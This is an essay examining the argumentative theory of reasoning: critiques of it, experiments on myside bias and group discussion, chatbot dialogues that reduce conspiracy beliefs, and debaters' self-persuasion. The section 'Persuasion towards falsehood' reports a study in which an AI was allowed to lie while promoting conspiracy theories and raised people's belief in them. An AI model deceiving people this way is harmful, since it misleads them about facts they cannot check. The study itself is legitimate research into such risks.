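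On the argumentative theory, reasoning should work badly when people are alone, because nobody is there to criticise their one-sided, undemanding arguments. Mercier suggests that a man who broods alone after a quarrel will find many reasons why it was all his partner's fault, while a neutral friend might have pointed out that the partner was right about something. People who disagree but share an interest in the right answer should reason much better together, but people who already agree may only become more extreme, since they give each other new reasons that nobody challenges.

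Decisions should show a similar pattern. When someone has no strong intuition about what to choose, reasoning should lead her to the option that is easiest to defend. That option will usually be decent, because other people's standards are often sensible, but sometimes a better one will be harder to justify.

Only some of these predictions distinguish the argumentative theory from the older view that reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs. Mercier points out that good reasoning in groups fits both views. But the older view gives no reason to expect people to reason badly alone. This is why he and Sperber have written so much about the failures of solitary reasoners, although they think reasoning usually leads people to good decisions.

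The theory also offers an explanation of motivated reasoning. People know that others may challenge some of their opinions, so they look for arguments in advance. In Ditto's experiments, people who got a bad result on a medical test thought of reasons why the test might be wrong. Mercier and Sperber argue that if wishes acted directly on beliefs, these people would have ignored the result instead of preparing a defence. Kunda had already proposed that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it to a dispassionate observer. The argumentative theory adds that they care about such an observer because they may have to justify their conclusion to real people.

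But the experiments on motivated reasoning are also a difficulty for the theory, because they show bias most clearly when people evaluate evidence, where Mercier and Sperber expect fairness. The Stanford students in the death penalty experiment, for instance, gave lower ratings to whichever study contradicted their view. Mercier and Sperber reply that these students already had an opinion to defend, so even when asked to evaluate a study, they were mostly producing arguments for or against it. Mercier adds that people may refuse to change their minds because of motives unrelated to reasoning, such as not wanting to look inconsistent.

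Both replies are plausible, but they make the prediction harder to test, because any biased evaluation a critic finds can always be attributed to the production of arguments or to some other mechanism. Mercier and Sperber do accept that some findings would count against their theory, such as evidence that people are deeply biased against good reasons that challenge their views, or that myside bias occurs throughout human thought and not only in reasoning. The most useful experiments therefore test how people respond to arguments of different quality against an opinion they hold. If good arguments moved them no more than bad ones, it would be hard to defend the theory by attributing the result to something other than evaluation.

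### Reasons as justifications

People also give reasons to justify what they have done, such as arriving late, voting a certain way, or leaving a job. Mercier and Sperber (2017), in *The Enigma of Reason*, proposed that justifying oneself, and judging other people's justifications, is a second function of reasoning. Giving reasons protects people's reputations and lets others know what to expect of them. Listeners use the reasons to decide whom to trust and how to work together.

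On this account, the reasons people give for their actions are often not what moved them. A man who turned down a job because he disliked the interviewer may tell his friends that the commute was too long, and believe it himself. Mercier and Sperber think that people choose the reasons they give mainly for their value as justifications, and that these reasons are a poor guide to what goes on in anyone's mind.

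In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci criticizes the proposal by asking what anyone gains from hearing reasons like these. If the commute had nothing to do with the man's decision, his friends have learned nothing about his motives and should be no better at predicting what he will do. Dogramaci compares the proposal to the claim that people sleep in order to rest, which is true but does not explain why sleep evolved.

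Mercier and Sperber also say that people use reasons to express commitments, which suggests a possible answer. Once the man has blamed the commute, he will look foolish if he takes another job even further away. His friends can therefore expect him to avoid long commutes, at least when they are watching, even though the commute did not affect his first decision. This works only if people lose some reputation when they act against the reasons they have given. That seems likely, but it is an extra assumption that would need its own evidence.

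### Who gains when a belief spreads?

Dogramaci's more serious objection concerns the myside bias, which is the main evidence for the argumentative theory. He agrees that a speaker would gain from being able to make others believe whatever suits her. But the myside bias gives her arguments for what she already believes, and she may not benefit from others believing it too. Suppose a woman knows of a wood full of edible mushrooms. She would be better off if her neighbours thought there were none, but her bias helps her argue that the wood is full of them. Mercier and Sperber therefore need to show that people generally benefit from making others share their beliefs, and Dogramaci thinks they have not.

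He goes further and argues that it generally does not benefit them. Suppose a speaker and a listener disagree about whether it will rain. If they have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to have misjudged it, so on average she gains nothing by winning him over. If she has better evidence and knows it, she can tell him what it is, which doesn't require biased reasoning. If she has better evidence without knowing it, pushing her view might help. But she would push just as hard when her evidence was worse, because she can't tell the two cases apart.

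Mercier read a draft of the critique and suggested that two people who disagree should both begin by assuming they are right, then let listeners sort the true beliefs from the false ones. But Dogramaci saw no reason why two people who stand firm should find the truth more efficiently than two who become less confident as soon as they discover the disagreement.

In their response to the 2011 commentaries, Mercier and Sperber wrote that speakers argue for whatever they benefit from others believing, but that when people coordinate their actions, they often all benefit from the truth. Suppose two hunters can only bring down a deer together. One thinks the herd is in the north valley, the other thinks it is in the south, and one of them is right. If they toss a coin, they will eat on half of such days. If they argue, and the one with the better case is right 70 per cent of the time, both will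 eat on 70 per cent of such days, so even the hunter who loses the argument benefits from it.

This shows that arguing can be useful, but two open-minded hunters could also discuss the evidence. Mercier and Sperber explain the bias by a division of labour. In a passage from their book that Dogramaci quotes, two engineers, Ella and Dick, must choose a bridge design. Each could study the advantages and disadvantages of both designs. Alternatively, Ella could argue for a suspension bridge and Dick for a cantilever bridge, and each could then judge the other's arguments. If it is easier to evaluate an argument than to find one, they will get the same result with less work.

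Suppose there are six good arguments for each design, and each engineer has time to find six in all. If each engineer finds three arguments at random for each design, they will find some of the same ones. There is a one in four chance that both will miss any given argument, so together they will find nine of the twelve on average. If each works on a different design instead, they will find all twelve.

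Dogramaci replies that building a bridge is an unusually difficult problem. He says the reasons for and against most everyday choices are easy to find, and when people miss them, it is usually because of myside bias. He allows that specialising might help in mathematics, where one person could spend a lifetime trying to prove a conjecture and another trying to refute it. The division of labour also does not by itself explain why people should argue for what they already believe, since Ella and Dick would save just as much time if they tossed a coin to decide who argued for which bridge.

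Mercier and Sperber have an answer to this, since they note that people are often better placed to find arguments for the view they favour, because they have information that others lack. Their account of intuition strengthens the point, because if most inference is unconscious, people will often have evidence without knowing that they have it. A hunter who feels sure that the herd went north may have noticed trampled grass an hour ago and forgotten it. If she looks for reasons to support her hunch, she may remember the grass and tell her companion about it. The case that Dogramaci treats as a last resort, in which a speaker has better evidence but doesn't realise it, could then be very common. And if her hunch was baseless, she will probably find only weak arguments, which a careful listener will reject.

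This is the best reply available, but it conflicts with another of Mercier and Sperber's claims, that people usually make up their reasons after the fact. If the hunter's search tends to produce something that merely sounds good, it will seldom recover the trampled grass. The reply also does not explain the case of the woman with the mushrooms, whose interests conflict with her neighbours'. She should want arguments for a falsehood, but her bias would supply them only if she came to believe the falsehood herself. (Some theorists do think that people evolved to deceive themselves so that they could deceive others better.) The advantages of persuasion alone therefore do not explain the myside bias. It makes evolutionary sense if our ancestors mostly argued with people whose interests they shared, often knew things they could not at first put into words, and had listeners who judged them fairly.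 All of this may be true of small groups that lived and hunted together, but nobody has shown how often it was.

Another critic, the cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles, proposed that people argue to show off. By exposing a lie or an inconsistency in public, a person advertises a skill that makes her a valuable ally. He preferred this explanation to shared knowledge, because natural selection does not favour a trait just because it makes a group better informed. Mercier and Sperber replied that they had individual advantages in mind too. They also pointed out that people who wanted to impress would look for the best possible argument, whereas people typically use the first one that will do. They compared reasoning to a crow's tail, which is drab but functional, rather than a peacock's.

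### Did thinking take over from arguing?

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), Jonathan Evans, a psychologist who had studied reasoning since the 1970s, accepted much of the theory. He agreed that people often use reasoning to justify what they already think, and that it may well have evolved for argument. But he thought it had since undergone what biologists call exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose comes to serve another. He argued that humans now use reasoning to think about possible futures and choose between them.

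Evans wrote that other animals can learn to repeat what worked in the past, but that this is little help with a problem nobody has faced before. Since 1945 political leaders have not used nuclear weapons on their enemies, presumably because they could foresee the catastrophe. Governments now base policy on detailed climate predictions. Evans also noted that people who are good at solving unfamiliar problems tend to have high general intelligence and a good working memory, and he thought Mercier and Sperber had overlooked this when they treated reasoning as a specialised mechanism.

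In part of their published response, Mercier and Sperber said that imagining and simulating the future are different abilities from reasoning, because a person can picture a disaster without considering any reason for a conclusion. These abilities may all rely on working memory, which would explain why people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. This distinction answers less of Evans's objection than it seems to, because planning based on imagined outcomes includes reasoning even in the narrow sense. A leader who pictures the effects of a nuclear war and therefore decides against it has used those effects as a reason.

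In the other part of the response, Mercier and Sperber do not rule out that reasoning helps people think on their own, or even that this helped it evolve. But a new use becomes a biological function only if it contributes enough to survival and reproduction. People use their mouths to play the trumpet, but that is not why mouths evolved. Mercier and Sperber maintain that argument is still the main function of reasoning, because this better explains the faults that Evans and others have found in it. If reasoning had evolved over a long time for solitary thought, we would expect people to be better at checking their own conclusions.

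Mercier and Sperber also think the form of private reasoning is a sign that reasoning evolved for conversation. Two other commentators, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, had suggested that solitary thinking serves the individual but has the structure of a dialogue. Mercier and Sperber asked why it should, since computer programs that reason do not usually have two sides argue back and forth, and a programmer who wanted only correct conclusions would not need to design one that did. A mechanism that evolved for conversation might well keep the structure of a dialogue when people use it alone.

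It remains puzzling that solitary reasoning did not improve. Dogramaci points out that hunter-gatherers must often have been in situations where some unbiased thinking would have helped them. He contrasts this with eyesight. Human eyes detect only a narrow range of wavelengths, partly because eyes first evolved in water, where those wavelengths travel best, before our ancestors moved onto land. But there is no evidence that our ancestors once lived in a world where nobody needed to think alone. Mercier and Sperber could answer that intuition already dealt with most solitary problems, so better private reasoning would have added little. They hold that intuition guides the vast majority of our actions, but we can't infer from this how much a little more reasoning would have helped.

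### A purpose is not a limit

If Mercier and Sperber are right, the claim that reasoning has no built-in purpose is false. Evans's version would not support the claim either, because he too accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument. The older view also gave reasoning a purpose, which was to improve beliefs and decisions, but those improvements are useful for almost any goal. An ability that evolved for persuasion is less neutral, because a person who sets out to persuade has usually chosen her conclusion before she looks for reasons.

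Our confidence in this depends on how well the theory fits the way people reason now, because, as Mercier and Sperber admit, there can hardly be any archaeological evidence of arguments. Anthropologists have, however, often seen people argue in small traditional societies. Mercier compares their method to working out what a tool is for. Someone who thinks a hammer is for driving screws can try it and find that it works badly. This is a reasonable way to test a theory about function, but it can't rule out a different history that would have led to the same strengths and weaknesses. Exchanging reasons with other people probably did much to shape reasoning. The more specific claim that evolution favoured the myside bias because it helped people persuade each other is less secure, given the gaps that Dogramaci found.

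Neither claim would show that people cannot redirect their reasoning to new goals, any more than the origin of legs shows that people cannot cycle. In one respect, reasoning should be especially easy to redirect, because people can argue about any subject, and a speaker may have to convince one listener to share his food and another to move camp. In remarks accompanying Mercier's essay, Haidt says that people at a scientific conference use their argumentative abilities for a new purpose, though each still tends to confirm his or her own ideas.

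Mercier and Sperber are more cautious about how far a person can direct her own reasoning. They write that a lawyer can deliberately look for arguments for a client, but that this is the exception, and even lawyers have limited control over when they start to reason and where it leads. They think that individuals can learn to question their own opinions, as the few people who solve Wason's puzzle alone presumably have, but only with effort and never completely. They leave open how much a culture can change the way its members reason. On their theory, a person may be able to redirect her reasoning toward a new goal, but that goal will have to compete with her habit of defending what she already thinks.

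Mercier and Sperber infer the purpose of reasoning from the way people reason today, so their evolutionary story can't establish that people have that habit. Evidence about present-day reasoning has to do so first. They say that if people could easily set the bias aside, or showed it only when arguing with someone, that would count against their theory.

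## Do people argue and judge arguments as the argumentative theory predicts?

Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people look for reasons that support their own side and settle for weak ones, but judge other people's reasons strictly and fairly. If so, people should reason better in a discussion than alone, and a good argument should move even someone who holds the opposite view. Simpler accounts predict some of this too. People in a group know more between them than any one of them does, so groups might do better even if no one in them judges arguments well. Overconfident people will also keep their weak arguments, whether or not reasoning evolved for persuasion.

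### Looking for reasons

Mercier describes an experiment in which people guessed which of two paintings others would prefer. Given a list of review titles to choose from, they then tended to pick reviews that seemed to praise the painting they had chosen. They had only just made the guess, so the bias did not depend on a long attachment to either painting.

Scientists should be a harder case for the theory, because their training teaches them to test their own ideas. *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning* (Mercier and Heintz, 2013) describes a 1977 experiment in which physical scientists, psychologists and church ministers tried another of Wason's puzzles. The experimenter says that 2, 4, 6 fits a secret rule, and participants try to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three and learning whether each one fits. In the usual version, the rule is that the numbers increase. Many people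 guess "even numbers going up in twos", try 8, 10, 12, and take the "yes" as confirmation. They would discover their mistake sooner by trying a set that their guess rules out, such as 1, 2, 3. Fewer than 40 per cent of the scientists found the rule, and many kept hypotheses that the answers had refuted. The ministers were better at questioning their own guesses.

The puzzle was outside the scientists' field, though, and they had nothing to gain from a particular rule. As Kunda noted, people generally test an idea by looking for cases that fit it, and they may do so without wanting to convince anybody. Mercier and Heintz also warn against treating every stubborn scientist as biased, since a strong prior belief can justify doubts about a surprising result. They conclude from historical and psychological evidence that scientists defend their own ideas much as other people do but also give way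 to good arguments. They think science succeeds because of its institutions rather than any difference in how scientists reason.

People therefore do search for reasons one-sidedly, but many theories can accommodate this. A more distinctive prediction of the argumentative theory is that people apply different standards to their own arguments and to other people's.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

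To test this, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tricked people into judging their own arguments (*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, 2016). In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems online, choosing among five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside another participant's answer and argument, and could change their answer.

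On one of the five problems, the reminder was false. The experimenters told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer, along with the argument they had written for it, as the other person's. (The method comes from research on "choice blindness", in which people often fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their answer.)

Afterwards, 53 per cent of participants said they had noticed the switch. Among the rest, 56 per cent rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers but 41 per cent of those for right ones, so they were not just dismissing any argument they thought was someone else's.

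A second experiment, with 174 people, showed how little participants had questioned their own arguments while writing them. They first gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it, with the option of changing the answer. Of those who would later miss the switch, 67 kept their answer to the crucial problem and 19 changed it. People changed 24 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so giving reasons did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. But when the experimenters presented their own arguments to them as a stranger's, they rejected 69 per cent of those for wrong answers and 43 per cent of those for right ones, or 58 per cent overall.

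The main weakness is that these figures leave out everyone who noticed the switch, about half the participants in each experiment. Those who noticed tended to be the better reasoners. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of those who had solved the problem noticed, compared with 41 per cent of those who got it wrong. In the second, the figures were 61 and 30 per cent. Someone who understands why her answer is right will probably recognise it when she sees it again, so many of the correct participants who remained may have been unsure of their reasons. If so, they would give up good arguments more readily than most people.

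The figure of 56 per cent may therefore be too high for people in general. Only 60 of the 237 participants, about a quarter, are known to have rejected their own argument without recognising it. But the experimenters excluded anyone who, after hearing the trick explained, claimed to have noticed it. Some of these people had probably been fooled, since in the first experiment only 32 per cent of them could say which problem the trick involved.

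The design also made participants look more discerning than they were. Among those who missed the switch in the first experiment, the share of correct answers rose from 41 to 62 per cent. The experimenters had told everyone who was wrong that they had given the right answer, and everyone who was right that they had given the most common wrong answer. If participants had rejected 56 per cent of the arguments regardless of quality, the share of correct answers would still have risen to about 51 per cent, because most had been wrong and the switch gave them the right answer. Some may also have recognised the right answer once they saw it, without finding any flaw in the argument against it.

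Overconfidence explains part of the result. A person who is too sure of what she takes to be her own answer will reject an argument against it, even one she wrote herself. But overconfidence does not explain why she would reject bad arguments more often than good ones. A better explanation is that people think harder about conclusions they disagree with, as they did in the experiments by Ditto and by Edwards and Smith. Trouche and colleagues accept that disagreement matters, and expect people to be as lax about a stranger's argument as about their own if they like its conclusion. The switch changed both who seemed to have written the argument and whether the participant seemed to disagree with it, so the experiments cannot show that people are strict with arguments because they are someone else's.

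### One member who is right

Wason's card puzzle provides the most dramatic evidence that people reason better together. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, the success rate was about 9 per cent among students working alone and about 70 per cent in groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reports these figures and cites two other comparisons, in which success rose from 9 to 50 per cent and from 20 to 63 per cent.

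A student who has worked out the answer can convince the others by asking them to imagine an A behind the 7, and then to name anything behind the 4 that would break the rule. The others can check each step themselves, so they don't have to trust her or consider her an expert.

Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", meaning one correct member is enough to make the whole group correct. In *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, Richardson and Keil (2022) explain that it occurs when the members share a set of concepts that lets one of them prove an answer right or wrong. Mathematics is the clearest case, and matters of taste are at the other extreme. If five friends disagree about whether a fruit is delicious, none of them can prove their answer to the rest.

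The evidence suggests that groups don't reach the right answer by following their most confident member. Richardson and Keil report that the strength of a person's argument predicts whether the majority will be persuaded, while the person's confidence does not. Mercier adds that on problems like the bat and ball, people who are very sure of a wrong answer are as likely to give it up after hearing the right argument as people who are less sure.

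Even so, "truth wins" cannot explain the whole rise. If 10 per cent of people can solve the puzzle, a group of five has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, chance of including at least one of them. If that person always convinced the others, 41 per cent of groups would succeed, not the 70 per cent that did. Some groups must have found an answer that none of their members had at the start. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, note that this happened in Moshman and Geil's experiment. For example, one student may realise that the 4 is useless while another wonders about the 7, and they can combine these ideas to solve the puzzle.

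The argumentative theory can explain why success on Wason's puzzle rises from 10 to 70 per cent when people discuss it in groups, but so can the simpler view that groups pool what their members know. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, participants competed in auctions instead of discussing the puzzle. They learned as much as people in ordinary discussion groups do, which the experimenters attributed to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs. Large gains on the puzzle therefore do not require people to give each other reasons. In ordinary conversation, people probably do pool their insights by arguing, but the rise is weaker evidence for a special talent for judging arguments than it first appears.

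### Syllogisms in groups

If people could always recognise a proof when they heard one, groups should do very well on any logic problem. Massolo and her colleagues tested this in Argentina with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Participants had to decide whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The first row below gives Moshman and Geil's result for comparison.

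| Task | Correct alone | Correct in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wason's card puzzle | 9% | 70% |
| Valid syllogisms about everyday facts | 68% | 81% |
| Invalid syllogisms about everyday facts | 74% | 70% |
| Syllogisms about abortion | 67% | 77% |

The two middle rows come from the first experiment in the 2024 paper, which had 239 students. Groups solved 76 per cent of the eight problems, and people working alone solved 71 per cent. All of the modest gain came from valid arguments. Groups did worse than individuals on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as this one: no writer is an actress, and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could still hold if every writer were a famous woman.

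Somebody has to think of that possibility to reject this argument, and people seldom look for reasons against a conclusion they already accept. In a group where everyone accepts it, nobody has a motive to look. This fits the argumentative theory, which predicts that discussion will do little good without disagreement. It also fits the view that people share a blind spot that discussion does not remove.

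Massolo and Traversi then looked at how the groups reached their answers, using one experiment with 115 students on the same factual syllogisms and another with 111 students on syllogisms about abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020. They concluded that "truth wins" best described the groups on factual topics, while groups discussing abortion tended to follow the majority. They tentatively suggested that members discussing abortion had tried to convert each other to a political position instead of looking for the correct answer.

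But most students got the factual problems right on their own, so the groups would usually have been correct whether they followed the truth or the majority. To tell the two apart, we have to look at groups in which only one member had been right beforehand. These groups reached the correct answer 27 per cent of the time on factual syllogisms and 41 per cent of the time (7 cases out of 17) on abortion, whereas guessing would have been right half the time. The group usually went against the lone correct member, and these few cases show no sign that politics made this worse.

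One reason may be that there were only two possible answers. A student who guesses whether the conclusion follows has an even chance of being right, but she has no proof to offer the others. Few people pick exactly the right cards in Wason's puzzle by luck, so those who get it right can usually explain why. "Truth wins" seems to hold only when someone in the group knows the proof, not whenever a proof exists.

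Another result is harder to reconcile with the theory's prediction that people will be most critical of arguments for conclusions they oppose. In the abortion experiment, students working alone correctly rejected 77 per cent of the invalid arguments for such conclusions, but groups rejected only 65 per cent. However, 92 per cent of the students favoured abortion rights, so few groups included any real disagreement.

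### When nobody can prove the answer

Most arguments outside a classroom concern questions that the people arguing can't settle by logic. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) tested discussion on such questions in *Thinking together*, asking 111 students to judge two true and two false news stories on a six-point scale. One of the false stories claimed that mammograms increase the risk of thyroid cancer. The students then either wrote down their reasons or spent six minutes discussing the story in groups of three, and judged it again.

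Students' accuracy on false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after a discussion, but only from 3.88 to 4.08 after writing alone, a rise that could easily have been chance. Of the 45 students whose partners had been more accurate, 30 improved, while 16 of the 44 whose partners had been less accurate got worse. Carbone and colleagues take this as evidence that the students were responding to good arguments, since simple conformity should pull people towards their partners' views whether those are right or wrong.

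A general rise in suspicion could produce the same pattern. If talking about a news story makes people more doubtful of it, they should become more accurate about false stories, whatever their partners think, and less accurate about true ones. Average accuracy on the true stories did fall, from 3.30 to 3.15, though again this may have been chance. In signal detection terms, part of the gain may come from a stricter threshold for believing things rather than a better ability to tell true from false. With only four stories and no preregistered analysis plan, the experiment is a promising first result at most.

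Mercier's review lists other tasks without provable answers that people have done better after discussion, including detecting lies, forecasting political and economic events and making medical diagnoses. Discussion improved on individual performance by no more than about 30 per cent, much less than on logic puzzles. Mercier adds that discussion only works well if the participants share some interest in getting the answer right.

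Discussion can also do harm when everyone starts on the same side. People who agree with each other come away with a more extreme version of their shared view, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. Mercier and Sperber again blame one-sided arguments that nobody challenges.

However, a group can polarise without anyone reasoning poorly at any single step. Suppose four friends each give even odds that a new bus lane will reduce traffic, and each then hears a different argument in its favour that raises the odds to three to one. If they share their arguments, and the arguments are independent, Bayes' rule takes each of them to 81 to one. This increase in confidence is justified if they came across the arguments by chance, but not if each looked only for arguments in favour, because then they could have missed any objections. Pooled knowledge and myside bias therefore both predict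 polarisation, but it is an error only when it results from myside bias.

It does not always happen, either. In four of Carbone and colleagues' groups, every member believed the false story they were about to discuss, but five of these 12 students decided after the discussion that it was false.

People seem to have some sense of when discussion will help. Richardson and Keil asked adults and children aged 7 to 10 whether someone with a question should consult a small group that discussed it or people who answered it separately. For puzzles such as sudoku, every age group preferred the discussion, even when ten times as many people answered separately. For questions such as which fruit is the world's favourite, adults and older children preferred separate answers. This makes sense, because discussion can sway people's guesses about fruit without giving them a way to correct mistakes.

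### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether arguments change minds than logic puzzles are. Someone who gives up a wrong answer to a puzzle loses very little, but people who believe a conspiracy theory may have held it for years and know a lot of supposed evidence for it. Many psychologists have also thought that people believe in conspiracies because they want to, for instance to feel that a frightening world is predictable, in which case facts should have almost no effect on their beliefs.

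In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because the counterarguments were too general. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. Each person then talked for about eight minutes with OpenAI's AI model GPT-4 Turbo. In the treatment group, the AI argued against the theory and replied to the person's specific evidence. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic.

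Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27 per cent of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Belief had not risen again when the researchers contacted these participants ten days and two months later.

Those are the figures as first published. The researchers later found that they had screened participants inconsistently, and *Science* attached a warning to the paper, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers maintain that the findings hold up in a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 include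 2,044 believers with complete answers, and their summary still reports a drop in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months.

Later experiments, several by the same researchers, have extended the result. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that it also holds for some of the oldest and most hostile conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a test of the method on 789 Americans within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes more recent work showing that such conversations can weaken conspiracy theories while they are still forming.

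Other follow-ups tested why the conversations work. People might simply defer to a machine they think is neutral or very knowledgeable. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* varied whether its 955 participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that this made no difference to the change in belief. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes.

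These findings count heavily against the idea that believers are immune to evidence. They support the argumentative theory less strongly, because any theory in which people learn from evidence predicts that they will learn from a lot of it. The original experiments also never tested bad arguments from the AI, so they could not show that people tell good arguments from bad.

### Persuasion towards falsehood

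Later experiments came closer to testing this. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about some conspiracy theory. An AI argued against the theory with some participants, and with others it argued in favour and was free to lie. Belief fell substantially in the first group and rose substantially in the second, and the experimenters found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it.

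This is a serious problem for the claim that listeners judge arguments strictly, but it does not mean that they judge at random. Arguments against the conspiracy theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

The last result suggests that the weakness is in checking premises, since a good case for a false conclusion was much harder to make when the speaker had to use true ones. A listener can usually check whether a conclusion follows from the reasons for it, but he can't check an invented statistic or a document that doesn't exist. If he knows nothing about the premises, he has to trust the speaker. Mercier and Sperber's theory therefore predicts that listeners will judge arguments well when they know something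 about the subject, and gives much less reason to expect this when a fluent stranger supplies all the facts.

The participants in these experiments were undecided, so we can learn little from the results about people with a conclusion to defend. The 2024 experiments are more informative about such people. Those who said their conspiracy theory was extremely important to their view of the world changed by only about 6 points, less than half the average in the first experiment. We would expect this if wanting to keep a belief makes people resist good arguments. But people who care most about a theory have probably also read the most about it, and knowing more supposed evidence for it would also make them change their minds less.

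### Producing, judging and separation

The best-supported predictions are that people look for reasons that support their own side, question those reasons very little, and do better in groups when a member can prove the answer. The prediction that they judge other people's arguments strictly and fairly also has support, but the evidence is more mixed. People can tell good arguments from bad ones when they can check them, but they often fail to spot an invalid argument, and plausible lies can persuade them about as well as facts.

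Separation therefore seems more likely to fail when people produce arguments than when they judge them. Someone who looks for reasons for an answer she already favours will usually find some and stop, so her conclusion depends on which answer she favoured at the start. If she favoured it because of a wish, the wish decides her conclusion. Her first answer matters much less when she hears a proof that it is wrong, as it did for the people who gave up wrong answers to the bat and ball problem however sure they had been.

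But hardly anyone wants the ball to cost 10p, and most of the experiments on fair judgement used puzzles like this. They show that people can give up an answer, but not whether people can as easily give up a belief they want to be true. Where people did have a stake, as in the death penalty experiments, they rated unwelcome evidence lower. Mercier and Sperber attribute this to people producing objections to it, and Mercier adds that if nobody answers the objections, people may end up more convinced of their original view.

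If Mercier is right, how far people fail to separate their reasoning from their goals depends partly on whether anyone is there to reply. A doctor can answer objections that the writer of a leaflet did not foresee. Mercier reports that messages in favour of flu vaccination have had little effect on people's views, whereas discussing vaccination with experts has significantly increased support for it.

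## What happens to beliefs when people are given a new goal?

If human intellect were neutral between goals, someone could take on a new goal and work hard for it without changing her mind about the facts. Experimenters can test this by giving people a goal at random, much as they assigned people to Team Spain or Team Greece, and comparing their beliefs afterwards. In most of these experiments, the goal is to persuade somebody. In others, they strengthen people's goal of being accurate by paying them to be correct or warning them that they may be biased.

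### Arguing a side chosen by lot

Competitive debaters have to argue for whichever side they draw. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments to find out whether having to argue for a position leads debaters to believe it.

At these tournaments, two teams of two people argue for a motion and two teams argue against it. One motion was to regret the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, and another was to support hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. A random draw determines which side each team argues. The debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, before a debate of about an hour. They all know the draw is random, so they have no reason to take it as a hint about which side is right.

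The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and right after each debate, before they heard who had won. They judged how likely factual statements were to be true. For the motion on freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the other debates on it, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. They also divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and a charity aligned with one side of the debate.

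The debaters could win money for accurate answers. If a debater gave a statement a probability of r, her chance of winning the prize was 1 − (1 − r)² if the statement was true and 1 − r² if it was false. Her chance was therefore highest when she reported the probability she believed. If she thought a statement was 70 per cent likely to be true and reported 0.7, her chance of winning was 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If she exaggerated and reported 0.9, it fell to 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75.

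Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups had the same factual beliefs on average. After preparing, they differed in the direction of the side they had drawn:

| Gap between the two sides | After preparation | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help one's side (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in one's side's case (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donation to a charity that suits one's side (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

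The donation gap after preparation could easily be due to chance, but the other gaps are statistically significant.

If a neutral person would give a statement an even chance of being true, a gap of 7 points means that the side it helps puts it at about 54 per cent and the other side at about 46. This is a modest shift. But the debaters' own political leanings made a difference of only 4.6 points on the same kind of question, so 15 minutes of preparing an arbitrary case affected their factual beliefs at least as much as being on the left or the right. (Nearly three-quarters of them leaned left, so politics probably divides the general public more.)

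Earlier laboratory experiments on self-persuasion found much larger effects, averaging 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 across the three measures here. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect the gap arose because journals prefer to publish large effects and laboratory researchers choose topics that leave a lot of room for self-persuasion. The topic does matter, since on the motion about private military companies, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

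### An hour of opposing arguments

The debate did not clearly bring the two sides closer together, as it should have if the debaters had listened to each other as neutral judges, since by the end they had all heard the same arguments. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed by about 2 points, while the gap in confidence widened by about 1 point in the two tournaments that measured it both before and after the debate. Either change could be due to chance. The experiment had about a four in five chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller fall.

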